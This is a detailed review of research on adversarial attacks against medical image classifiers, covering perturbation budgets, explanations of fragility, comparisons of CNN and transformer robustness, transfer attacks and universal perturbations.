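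Later tests at smaller budgets show that ordinary ImageNet networks also fail below one grey level. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reports untargeted attacks on 20 publicly available networks, using 1,000 test images. Assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level. At that budget, AutoAttack cut the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet from 77.6% to 13.2%. At 0.003, about three quarters of a grey level, its accuracy fell to 0.2%. At 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, none of the 20 networks had accuracy above 0.1%.

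In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021), PGD could change each pixel value by at most one grey level, and it took eight steps of an eighth of a level each. Every ImageNet network tested lost accuracy.

Some difference between ImageNet and medical networks remains at the smallest budgets. Under PGD at about 0.26/255, the 50-layer ImageNet ResNet that Shao and colleagues tested kept 28% accuracy, while the two-class X-ray network kept 0.6% at 0.3/255. The number of classes can't explain this, because having 1,000 classes should make the ImageNet network easier to fool. But the X-ray network performed poorly even without an attack, with an AUC of 61%, so it is weak evidence about medical networks in general.

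Yao and colleagues found an even larger gap. To reach a 95% success rate, their targeted attack needed a budget of at least 0.5/256 on chest X-rays and 8/256 on CIFAR-10, a sixteenfold difference. However, CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, with 3,072 pixel values against 196,608 in the X-rays. The CIFAR-10 attack also had to reach one particular class out of ten, whereas the X-ray attack had only one alternative class to reach.

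The fairest comparison is by Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*. They trained the same six network designs on seven sets of radiology images and four sets of natural images, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Every task had two classes, all images were resized to 224 × 224 pixels, and the training sets were matched in size, at 500 to 1,750 images. When they ran FGSM with budgets from 1 to 8 grey levels, the loss typically rose more on the medical images.

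Their explanation is a property of the data that they call label sharpness:

K = max |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖,

where the maximum is over pairs of images in a sample of 1,000. The labels y are 0 or 1, so the numerator is 1 for two images from different classes and 0 otherwise. K is therefore 1 divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. It came out about 2.5 times higher for the medical sets. This makes sense, because a small tumour changes the label of a breast MRI while leaving most of the image alone, whereas a cat and a truck look different all over.

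If two very similar images have different labels, a network that classifies both correctly must change its answer over a short distance, so a small perturbation can be enough for an attack. Konz and Mazurowski proved that, with enough training data, a lower bound on the average perturbation needed to fool the network shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the sharpness of the labels. Because this is only a lower bound, a network trained on sharp labels could still be more robust than the bound guarantees.

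The measurements fit this account moderately well. The correlation between label sharpness and the rise in loss ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 across networks at 1/255, and from 0.18 to 0.58 at 8/255. Konz and Mazurowski also tested a set of skin images and found that the properties of the set and of the networks trained on it often fell between those for the radiology and natural image sets. That agrees with the table above, where FGSM did worst on skin.

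The main weakness is that they used only FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM gains little from a larger budget on photographs, so part of the measured gap may be a difference in how well a single step works. The correlations also include only 11 data sets from two broad groups, so any other difference between radiology and natural images could produce them. Medical networks are probably somewhat more fragile, at least for radiology images, but no like-for-like experiment supports the eightfold difference in budgets.

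### Flat images and volumes

The budget needed to fool a network also varies within medicine. Yao and colleagues attacked a network that read 3D CT scans of the brain and found that it failed at smaller budgets than their networks for 2D images. They had 1,486 scans from a partner hospital, each labelled with one of four causes of bleeding, such as an aneurysm or high blood pressure. They ran BIM with budgets from 0.01/256 to 0.2/256, and it fooled the 3D network more often than the 2D ones, most clearly at 0.02/256.

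That is a fiftieth of a grey level on an 8-bit scale. CT scanners usually record 4,096 levels, but even on that scale the change is only about a third of one level. As with the smallest X-ray budgets, rounding would probably erase the attack if someone saved the altered scan in its normal format.

Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of inputs. They count 30 × 270 × 270 values in a scan, or about 2.2 million, which is 11 times as many as in a flat image of 256 × 256 pixels with three colour channels. According to the linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, the more inputs there are, the less each one has to change.

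The comparison alone is weak evidence for this, because the 3D network was an 18-layer ResNet with four classes, while the other was a 50-layer ResNet with two classes, trained on other parts of the body. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a second test using only the scans. When they halved the resolution in each dimension, leaving an eighth of the values, the network became much harder to fool.

This check keeps the organ and the diagnosis the same, so it is better evidence that size matters. But shrinking a scan also removes its finest detail. If the network relied on that detail and the attack exploited it, losing the detail would improve robustness, whether or not size itself matters. Ma and colleagues also pointed out that size cannot explain the original comparison with ImageNet, because their medical images were as large as ImageNet's.

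### Texture and oversized networks

Ma and colleagues offered two explanations of their own, one about the images and one about the networks.

The first explanation is that biological texture makes the network sensitive in too many places. Saliency maps show how strongly the loss responds to a small change at each pixel. In some of the medical examples, the sensitive area covered much more of the image than in the photographs, including areas not necessarily related to the diagnosis.

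This is plausible, because a sign step of a given size changes the loss more when more pixels have large gradients. But saliency maps are usually scaled so that each image's most sensitive point is brightest, so they show how widely the sensitivity is spread but not how large it is in total. Ma and colleagues called the texture argument only a partial answer, since some photographs also have complex textures.

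*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) provides more recent evidence on texture, from a network used to help choose scanner settings. Successful attacks left most overall image statistics stable but changed certain texture measurements in a consistent way. These changes accompanied the errors, but they don't show that texture makes the network fragile, because almost any fine-grained perturbation will alter local texture. The network was also harder to fool than the classifiers above. An optimisation-based attack succeeded in close to 50% of cases on both classification and localisation tasks.

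The second explanation, which Ma and colleagues considered more important, is that the networks are too large for the task. ResNet-50 was built to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When Ma and colleagues averaged the activations of one of its intermediate layers, medical images produced simpler patterns than photographs did. The researchers took this as a sign that the medical tasks don't need such a complex network, and argued that the excess capacity makes the loss surface too steep.

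They mapped the loss surface by changing each image in two directions at once, one given by the sign of the network's own gradient and the other by separately trained substitute networks. As they increased each change from 0 to 8/255, the loss rose sharply around the medical images but stayed fairly flat around the photographs.

The surface is flat out to eight grey levels, which is strange because ImageNet networks fail at less than one. This is probably because both of the plot's directions are fixed at the original image, as in FGSM. An iterative attack can change direction and follow a steep path outside the plot. The plots are good evidence that medical networks are more vulnerable to a single step, which Konz and Mazurowski also measured, but they are much weaker evidence about BIM or PGD.

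The plots also don't show what makes the surface steep. A steep loss around an image more or less means that the image is easy to attack, whatever the cause. The direct test would be to train smaller networks on the same medical images and see whether they are harder to attack, but Ma and colleagues used ResNet-50 throughout.

On ImageNet, smaller networks don't seem to be safer. When Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack at a quarter of a grey level, MobileNet, with 4 million weights, kept 8% accuracy, a ResNet with 12 million kept 14%, and VGG16, with 138 million, kept 17%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be more robust. Having many weights is therefore not enough to make a network fragile. These results don't refute the explanation, because it concerns size relative to the difficulty of the task, and ImageNet is much harder than a two-class diagnosis.

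### Patterns that predict the diagnosis but break easily

A third explanation starts with how fragility helps the network. In an experiment on colon tissue, Mouton and colleagues showed that patterns may help to predict the label even if a tiny perturbation can replace them. They call these patterns nonrobust features.

A study reported in April 2026 covered five MedMNIST collections: colon tissue, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound. On each, the researchers used 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 to make the classifier assign every correctly classified training image to a randomly drawn class. They then trained a new network only on these altered images, with the drawn classes as labels.

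Suppose an X-ray shows a healthy child and the randomly drawn class is "pneumonia". The altered X-ray still looks healthy to a radiologist, but it is labeled "pneumonia" and has the faint patterns that the first network associated with pneumonia. Because the classes are drawn at random, the visible signs of disease are unrelated to the new labels. If the new network could learn only from those signs, it would do no better than guessing on the real test images.

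On PneumoniaMNIST, the new network reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, where guessing gives 50%. On PathMNIST, the colon-tissue collection, it reached 59%, against 89% for an ordinary network, so the faint patterns carry much of the information but not all of it. Results were also well above chance on the other three collections, and they remained so when Mouton and colleagues doubled the budget to 8/255.

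They took care to keep other information out. In particular, they avoided the usual practice in medical studies of starting from a network already trained on photographs, because it would have brought features of its own. Some information could still leak in if PGD slightly strengthens the visible signs of the drawn class as well as the invisible ones, because the new network could learn from the visible signs too. With a budget of four grey levels this effect is probably small, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

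If this account is right, a network can be easy to fool without being too large or relying on the wrong part of the image. It would be using real information, which would explain why networks trained to do without that information lose some accuracy. The sensitive areas outside the lesion, which the texture argument treats as distractions, may contain patterns that help predict the label within that collection.

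Those patterns may or may not be related to disease. Mouton and colleagues also tested the new networks on images with artificial noise, blur, compression and similar defects. Accuracy fell to just above chance on every collection except PneumoniaMNIST. Ordinary changes in image quality can therefore erase the patterns, even without an attack.

The images were only 32 × 32 pixels, and all the networks had the same convolutional design, so the share of information in such patterns could be quite different at full resolution. The account also provides little evidence on whether medical networks are worse than others. Mouton and colleagues borrowed their method from earlier work on everyday photographs, where networks learned the same kind of fragile pattern.

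## Do some architectures resist better than others?

Some architectures need a larger perturbation than others before they fail, but there is no good evidence that any withstands a strong white-box attack without adversarial training. The clearest medical result is on cancer slides, where a transformer was several times more resistant than two convolutional networks to changes of less than half a grey level. Most other comparisons vary several things at once, and a few use attacks that probably didn't work.

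### Filters, patches and frequencies

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters over the image. Each filter in the first layer covers only a few neighbouring pixels, and later layers combine these local results over increasingly large areas. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its attention layers then update each patch's list with a weighted mix of all the others, using weights computed from the image. A changed pixel can therefore affect how the network represents distant parts of the image from the first layer on. Hybrid networks put convolutional layers before the attention layers, and the Swin transformer limits attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer.

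According to *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022), convolutional networks rely more on high-frequency detail, which changes from one pixel to the next like grain in a photograph, while transformers rely more on low-frequency detail, which changes gradually. Ordinary gradient attacks mostly add high-frequency detail, which would put convolutional networks at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues therefore built an attack that could also change an image's phase, the positions of the waves that make up the picture. On everyday photographs, changing pixels directly worked best against ResNets, but changing the phase worked best against ViT and Swin.

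*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) includes a similar test, with attacks restricted to one range of frequencies. Low-frequency attacks with a budget of 16/255 left ResNet-50 with 88% accuracy and a small ViT with 69%. High-frequency attacks with a budget of 1/255 left the ViT slightly ahead, at 77% against 73%. But an unrestricted attack at 1/255 reduced the ViT to 19% and ResNet-50 to 30%, so the ViT's advantage against high-frequency attacks did not carry over to unrestricted ones.

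Smoother networks may also resist attacks better. If the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation budget, a network with smaller gradients needs a larger perturbation before it fails. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) measured consistently smaller gradients in a ViT than in a ResNet. Small gradients alone don't establish robustness, because an overconfident network has them too, and only a strong attack can distinguish the two cases.

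### Are smaller networks safer?

Ma and colleagues had blamed the fragility of medical networks on their excessive size, but tested only ResNet-50. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* by comparing a plain five-layer convolutional network with ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on three tasks: pneumonia in chest X-rays, melanoma in skin images, and four classes of retinal scan. They trained every network from scratch on each of ten random splits of the data and attacked it with FGSM and 20-step PGD. The paper gives no unit for the perturbation limit, but it appears to be grey levels.

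| Accuracy | 5-layer network | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, no attack | 96.4% | 97.4% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| X-ray, PGD, ε = 1 | 88.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Skin, PGD, ε = 0.1 | 92.6% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| Retinal scan, PGD, ε = 2 | 78.4% | 55.9% | 35.2% | 38.0% | 36.1% |

Rodriguez and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest network that performs adequately. For each task, they chose the budget with the widest gap, but the five-layer network's lead is large even allowing for that. Among the ResNets, the 8-layer version did best each time, but the order of the other three varies. On the skin images, the ResNets' results also varied by 8 to 16 points (one standard deviation) between training runs, so those differences mean little.

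It is less clear that size is the cause. "Complexity" here means the number of layers, but the five-layer network has about 8.5 million weights, because it uses 7 × 7 filters, with 32 in the first layer and double the number in each layer after that. ResNets with 20 or 32 layers usually have fewer than half a million. If Rodriguez and colleagues used the usual versions, the most robust network had many more weights than some of the fragile ones. Unlike all the ResNets, it also had large filters and no skip connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it), and either difference could explain the gap.

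The experiment also has smaller problems. The attack aimed at the least likely class, which makes the four-class retinal task harder for the attacker. The clean accuracies of all four ResNets are identical to two decimal places on the skin images and the retinal scans, which looks like a copying error. Without a gradient-free attack for comparison, the experiment can't rule out that PGD simply worked badly on the five-layer network.

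Larger networks had already looked more robust on everyday photographs, and Kim and colleagues found the same there for both ResNets and ViTs under every type of attack they tried. A result in *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (Deem, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) also goes against the advice to choose small networks. The paper compared networks that sort brain MRI scans into three tumour types. Of the three networks it examined most closely, the deepest, with 152 layers, was the most robust to white-box FGSM, losing about 22 points of accuracy at a budget of roughly eight grey levels. However, that network also splits each block into parallel paths, so depth wasn't the only difference here either.

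### Transformers on cancer slides

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues made the most informative medical comparison between convolutional and attention-based networks. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer on slides from 897 patients, and tested them on slides from 249 patients at another hospital. The networks classified small tiles cut from each slide, and each patient's score was the average over the tiles. Without an attack, the two networks had similar AUCs of 96.0% and 95.8%.

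They then ran PGD with budgets of 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest budget is 0.38 of a grey level. The ResNet's AUC fell to 91.9%, 74.9% and 42.9%, while the ViT's fell only to 94.4%, 90.8% and 82.7%. Over five training runs, the difference was statistically significant at the two larger budgets but not at the smallest. On a second task, distinguishing two subtypes of stomach cancer, the ResNet's AUC fell from 78.2% to zero, meaning it ranked every pair of patients with different subtypes in the wrong order. The ViT was again significantly more robust.

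To check whether the ViT's advantage came from its size or its larger pretraining set, they added BiT, a ResNet variant with more weights and more pretraining than the original. They attacked all three networks on 450 tiles. AutoAttack succeeded at these rates:

| AutoAttack success | 0.06/255 | 0.19/255 | 0.38/255 | 25.5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 33.1% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| BiT | 19.8% | 44.4% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
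| ViT | 2.0% | 6.4% | 13.3% | 55.8% |

BiT did worse than the ordinary ResNet, so more weights and more pretraining images don't by themselves explain the ViT's lead. AutoAttack succeeded about four to seven times as often on the ResNet as on the ViT, which is a smaller gap than the abstract suggests when it calls ViTs "orders of magnitude more robust".

The success rates in the last column are lower than expected, since 25 grey levels should be enough to flip nearly every image. The paper probably counts successes over all tiles, including those the network got wrong before the attack. Square Attack alone gave exactly the same three percentages at this budget, which would happen if both attacks flipped every tile the network had got right and no others. If so, the usual success rate, which counts only tiles the network got right before the attack, would be 100% for all three networks. At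 0.38/255, it would be about 89% for the ResNet, 98% for BiT and 24% for the ViT.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also found that the ViT's features formed tighter, more widely separated clusters for each cancer subtype, and that the attack disturbed these clusters less. This fits the results, but it may only be another description of them, since an image far from other classes in feature space is usually harder to move across the boundary.

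The experiment leaves out the range that matters most in practice. Its three small budgets are too small to survive rounding to 8 bits, and the next, 25 grey levels, defeats every model, so it doesn't show whether the ViT would still have led at one or two grey levels. In the test on photographs described above, a small ViT was already behind ResNet-50 at one grey level.

### Matched training narrows the gap

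Researchers working with everyday photographs had argued about the same question a year earlier. Shao and colleagues concluded that transformers were more robust. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, their ViT-B/16 kept 39.8% accuracy, while a 50-layer ResNet fell to 13.2%.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such comparisons were unfair. ViT-B has about 86 million weights and ResNet-50 about 25 million, and the two kinds of network usually differ in their training images, training time and data augmentation (random changes to the training images). The team compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights, and trained both on the same images for the same number of passes. On unaltered images, ResNet-50 was 76.9% accurate and DeiT-S 76.8%.

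At a budget of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. That gap is about 4 points, compared with more than 26 in the earlier study. At 4/255, both networks scored zero. But DeiT-S was trained with stronger augmentation and a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), so the remaining 4 points may not come from attention either. After adversarial training, the two networks tied once the ResNet used the transformer's smoother activation function. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), two much larger adversarially trained networks of equal size, one of each kind, are only about 2 points apart.

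The pathology experiment controlled for only some of these differences. BiT had more weights and pretraining images than the ResNet but did not share the ViT's whole training recipe. Its poor result also fits a pattern Kim and colleagues found on photographs. At moderate perturbations, a ViT pretrained on a larger image set was more robust than one trained on a smaller set, but at very small perturbations it was less robust. This pattern could help explain why Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that more pretraining data improved robustness, while Shao and colleagues found no benefit.

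The results on hybrids conflict as well. Shao and colleagues found that putting ResNet layers in front of ViT-B/16 lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.8% to 27.7%. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that hybrids were more robust than both plain ViTs and ResNets. But in that test the attack had to work across random transformations of the image, which is a different task for the attacker.

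### Rankings that depend on the attack

Bhojanapalli and colleagues noticed that ViTs looked worse relative to comparable ResNets under FGSM than under PGD. Testing only with FGSM could therefore lead to a different conclusion about the same two networks than testing with PGD.

The same thing happened in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, published in April 2026. ZACH-ViT is a compact transformer that ignores the order of the patches, on the theory that position matters less in many medical images than in photographs. The experiment compared it with a basic small transformer (Minimal-ViT) and two networks that pool evidence from separate pieces of an image, ABMIL and TransMIL. All four had fewer than a million weights and were trained from scratch on 50 images per class, on seven MedMNIST collections and with five random seeds. The attacks were FGSM and 10-step PGD with steps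 of ε/4, at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, with scores averaged over the four budgets. The table gives each network's average rank over the seven collections, where 1 is best.

| Mean rank | ABMIL | Minimal-ViT | TransMIL | ZACH-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.29 | 3.43 | 1.71 | 1.57 |
| FGSM | 3.00 | 2.57 | 2.43 | 2.00 |
| PGD | 2.00 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.29 |

ABMIL moved from last place under FGSM to first under PGD, though its own scores hardly changed. On PneumoniaMNIST, for example, its score fell only from 0.316 under FGSM to 0.309 under PGD, while ZACH-ViT's fell from 0.282 to 0.231. ABMIL's loss may be so close to linear that PGD's extra steps add little, or PGD may have got stuck.

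ABMIL had also learned the task less well than TransMIL. Without an attack, its F1 score on BloodMNIST (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, here averaged over the classes) was 0.23, compared with 0.63 for TransMIL. A network that has barely learned the task may change its predictions less under attack because they depend little on the image.

All four networks did very badly under both attacks. On OCTMNIST, the best F1 score under PGD was 0.04, so the ranks there compare networks that had all failed. The paper treats the ranks as a coarse signal and doesn't claim that ZACH-ViT is robust. The comparison also has no ordinary convolutional network, so it can't settle the dispute over transformers.

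A robustness ranking from one attack can disappear completely under another, as a malaria study from May 2026 shows. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) trained MobileNetV3, a small ViT and a small Swin transformer on 27,558 images of blood cells. They also compressed the networks by storing weights as 8-bit integers. In one FGSM test, the compressed Swin kept 68% accuracy and the uncompressed version 15%, which suggested that compression protected the network. Under 20-step PGD at about eight grey levels, MobileNetV3, the ViT and the compressed Swin all fell to exactly 0%.

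Hasan and colleagues attribute the earlier result to gradient masking. The procedure they describe suggests a simpler possible explanation, because it computes the perturbations on the uncompressed network and then tests them on both versions. A perturbation budget that reduces every network's accuracy to zero can't show which network is most robust. They would have needed results at smaller budgets, where some networks still classify images correctly.

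### Attacks that probably failed

High accuracy under attack can also mean that the attack is broken. Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, added a soft-attention block, which gives some image regions more weight, near the end of two convolutional networks. The networks classified skin, retina and chest X-ray images.

The attention block made ResNet-50 more resistant on skin images. At a PGD budget of 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, the ordinary network had 0% accuracy, while the one with attention was still better than chance. The block also helped on retinal images, but mainly at budgets so large that the changes would be obvious. It made almost no difference on either task with InceptionResNetV2, another convolutional network.

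The X-ray results are hard to believe. Both versions of ResNet-50 still had 80.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.32, or about 82 grey levels, although Ma and colleagues had reduced a ResNet-50 to 0% on the same task with a budget of one grey level. Wasserman's own InceptionResNetV2 also failed at far smaller budgets, and the version with attention failed first. The identical scores could mean that both ResNets gave the same answer for every image, regardless of the attack. PGD would then have had no useful gradient, and the 80.5% accuracy would not be evidence of robustness.

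*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, by Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), makes the opposite error, with results that make transformers look easier to fool. It reports white-box success rates, averaged for each of four medical data sets, of at least 99.5% on transformers and between 79.6% and 99.5% on convolutional networks. These rates include every image misclassified after the perturbation, but the networks had trained only on everyday photographs and would have got most of the medical images wrong without any attack. Counting these errors as successes would also explain why the rate for convolutional networks stayed between 93% and 94% as the perturbation budget grew from 2 to 32 grey levels.

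### Newer designs

State-space models, a more recent alternative to attention, process the patches as a sequence and carry a running summary from one to the next. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) compared one such model, VMamba, with Swin on everyday photographs, using attacks that changed each pixel by at most one grey level. The larger VMamba kept 4.1 points more accuracy than Swin under FGSM and 12.2 points more under PGD. It is unknown whether this advantage carries over to medical images, and the difference between transformers and convolutional networks on photographs shrank once researchers trained both the same way.

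The question matters more for medical foundation models, which train on very large image collections and supply features for many tasks. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* notes that pathology models mostly use ViTs and that attackers can exploit the way attention links distant patches. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) attacked the features of medical transformers directly and found that unnoticeable changes to an image could make its features match those of a completely different one. A classifier that receives only those features could not tell the two images apart.

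These attacks show that a transformer backbone isn't enough to make a medical model safe, but they were not run on a convolutional network trained for the same task for comparison. The pathology experiment remains the best reason to prefer a transformer when two models are otherwise equal. However, the advantage was measured only for perturbations smaller than half a grey level, and an attacker who can alter the image at all can usually change pixel values by a full level.

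## Does an attack computed on one model work on another?

An attack computed on one model often works on another, but the success rate ranges from nearly zero to nearly 100%, depending mainly on how similar the two models are. On retinal photographs and chest X-rays, attacks transfer best when both networks started from the same ImageNet weights and were trained on the same images. The choice of attack also matters, because a perturbation that fits the model it was computed on too closely may have little effect on others.

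### Close boundaries

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one per diagnosis, and an attack pushes an image over the boundary of its region. Two networks trained for the same task have different boundaries, but *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) cites earlier measurements in which the boundaries of different networks were on average closer to each other than to the images. Suppose an image lies 10 units from the boundary of the substitute, the network used to compute the attack, and the boundary of the target network is 2 units further in the same direction. Moving the image 10.5 units that way fools only the substitute, but moving it 13 units fools both.

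The networks' decision boundaries are probably close because networks trained on similar images learn many of the same faint patterns. In the colon-tissue experiment by Mouton and colleagues, the patterns that fooled one network were enough to train another. A perturbation that imitates such patterns can therefore mislead several networks.

Because two models' decision boundaries don't coincide, a transfer attack usually needs a larger perturbation than a white-box attack. When Bortsova and colleagues transferred PGD perturbations between networks that read retinal photographs, the target's AUC fell from 86% to 72% at about 1.3 grey levels, to 56% at 2.5 and to 34% at 7.7. When they shuffled each perturbation's pixels as a control, the AUC stayed at 84% or above. On X-rays, the changes were faintly visible at 2.5 grey levels. Ma and colleagues had called medical systems easy to attack after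 white-box tests at one grey level, but Bortsova's group doubts that this holds for an attacker without access to the model.

### Overfitting to the substitute

More iterations can make an attack transfer worse. The clearest figures come from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark on everyday photographs by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026). They attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 images with a budget of 16 grey levels, using 10 steps for the iterative attacks, and tested the attacked images on other models. The last column gives results against a defence that cleans the image with a diffusion model before classifying it.

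| Attack success | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Cleaned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 15.8% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 8.7% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 13.3% |
| Momentum and shifts | 97.8% | 57.9% | 38.9% | 15.3% | 19.0% | 32.3% |

BIM fooled the substitute nearly every time but did worse than FGSM on every other model, because its later steps follow details of the substitute's loss that other networks don't share. PGD also transferred worse than FGSM at small budgets in the retinal experiment. At 2.5 grey levels, FGSM lowered the target's AUC to 44%, while PGD lowered it only to 56%. The two attacks did about equally well on X-rays and pathology images.

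Momentum, which adds earlier gradients to the current one, makes the search less dependent on the details at any single point. Another method is to average the gradient over slightly shifted copies of the image, so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel positions. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, so attacks usually blur a single gradient instead, which has nearly the same effect if the network responds similarly to shifted images. In the benchmark, blurring gave little or no advantage over momentum on ordinary networks and was worse on Swin, but it more than doubled success against the cleaning defence. This makes sense because cleaning removes fine-grained noise more easily than smooth changes.

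The attacker can also average the outputs of several substitutes, so that the perturbation has to work on all of them. With four convolutional substitutes instead of one, the momentum attack's success rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. The strongest attack in the benchmark, which combines many random transformations with random perturbations, reached 90.6% on ViT with ResNet-50 as the only substitute. Weak transfer with plain PGD is therefore poor evidence that a better attack would also transfer weakly.

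### Pretraining, training data and architecture

Most medical networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, and Bortsova and colleagues tested whether this shared origin helps an attacker. They trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks, starting from either ImageNet or random weights, to detect referable diabetic retinopathy, 14 findings on chest X-rays, and metastases in lymph-node tissue. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over FGSM and PGD attacks at 2.5 grey levels, where a lower AUC means the attack transferred better.

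| Target's AUC | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no attack | 94% | 78% | 87% |
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0% | 31% | 61% |
| Both pretrained, different architectures | 24% | 50% | 75% |
| Random start, no attack | 86% | 75% | 87% |
| Both random, same architecture | 44% | 48% | 41% |
| Both random, different architectures | 55% | 64% | 71% |

Pretraining made attacks transfer much more easily on retinal images and X-rays, even between different architectures, but less easily on pathology images. Bortsova's group noticed that it helped the attacker most on the tasks where it most improved diagnosis. Pretraining raised the clean AUC by 8 points on retinal images, 3 on X-rays and none on pathology. They suggest that networks keep more of their ImageNet features when those features are useful, and so stay more alike. Three tasks are too few to establish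 that relationship, but similar features would explain why pretraining helps attacks transfer even between different architectures, which don't start from identical weights.

One experiment tested the role of training data by splitting each training collection into two halves with no patients in common. For randomly initialised networks of the same architecture, training the substitute on the other half from the target raised the retinal target's AUC under attack from 44% to 56%, and the pathology target's from 41% to 67%. Then halving the substitute's training data raised the retinal figure to 75%. Changing the architecture mattered more than changing the data for X-rays and pathology images, and about as much for retinal images.

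In one of the first medical transfer attacks, Finlayson and colleagues cut a retinal classifier's accuracy to 0.01% with a perturbation computed on a substitute model. The substitute had the same architecture and training data as the target. An outsider attacking a hospital's private model would rarely have both advantages.

Private data alone may not be enough protection, however. Bortsova's group also trained targets on about a tenth of one half of the data and attacked them using substitutes trained on the other half. A pretrained retinal network still fell from 88% to 13% when the architectures matched. A randomly initialised one fell only from 61% to 60%, but it had barely learned the task. The group recommends less standard architectures, less public data and less disclosure of a system's design, in addition to explicit defences. Giving up pretraining would reduce performance on retinal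 images, where it added those 8 points of AUC.

A larger experiment outside medicine separates the same factors more carefully. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 networks to recognise faked faces, covering every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Under AutoAttack, a shared architecture added 22 percentage points to the success rate, shared pretraining added 9 and shared training data added 3. With an attack averaged over small rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise, shared pretraining added 21 points, training data 19 and architecture 13. Which similarity matters most therefore depends partly on the attack.

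The average success rate was 7% for AutoAttack and 20% for the averaged attack. But when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if any perturbation from a pool of substitutes fooled the target, the rate was 64%, even when no substitute shared the target's architecture or its full training set. This is an upper bound, because a real attacker may not know which perturbation will work. It is still a reason to be cautious about tests that use a single substitute, such as the malaria experiment by Hasan and colleagues. Their Swin transformer kept 82% accuracy against perturbations computed on MobileNetV3 with a budget of about 25 grey levels, but it had little resistance to white-box attacks.

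### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on most images it is added to. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto computed such patterns in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (2021). They started with an empty pattern, went through the training images in random order, and added an FGSM perturbation for each, keeping the total within a limit. They did this for seven convolutional architectures, all fine-tuned from ImageNet weights.

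Limited to about 10 grey levels, the patterns changed the predicted class of 83% to 90% of skin images, depending on the architecture, and of 49% to 80% of chest X-rays. On retinal scans, with a limit of about 15 levels, they changed 72% to 75%. Random patterns of the same size changed at most 15%. These fooling rates count every changed prediction, whether or not the original was correct.

The patterns often made the networks assign nearly every image to one or two classes. The retinal test set had four classes of equal size, so a network that gave the same answer for every scan would change about 75% of its correct predictions, and the observed share was close to that. The two VGG networks had fooling rates near 50% on X-rays because that test set had two classes of equal size.

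Hirano and colleagues attacked seven architectures but computed a separate pattern for each, so those results aren't evidence of transfer. When they tried patterns made for Inception-v3 on the other architectures, the average fooling rate was about 45% on skin images, 10% on X-rays and 2% on retinal scans. Targeted patterns did no better on the other networks than no pattern at all. The networks had ImageNet pretraining and medical training data in common, so sharing both doesn't guarantee transfer for every kind of attack.

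In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) generated universal patterns from everyday photographs and found that they also worked on medical networks pretrained on such photographs. Keeping patient images private therefore doesn't rule out the attack.

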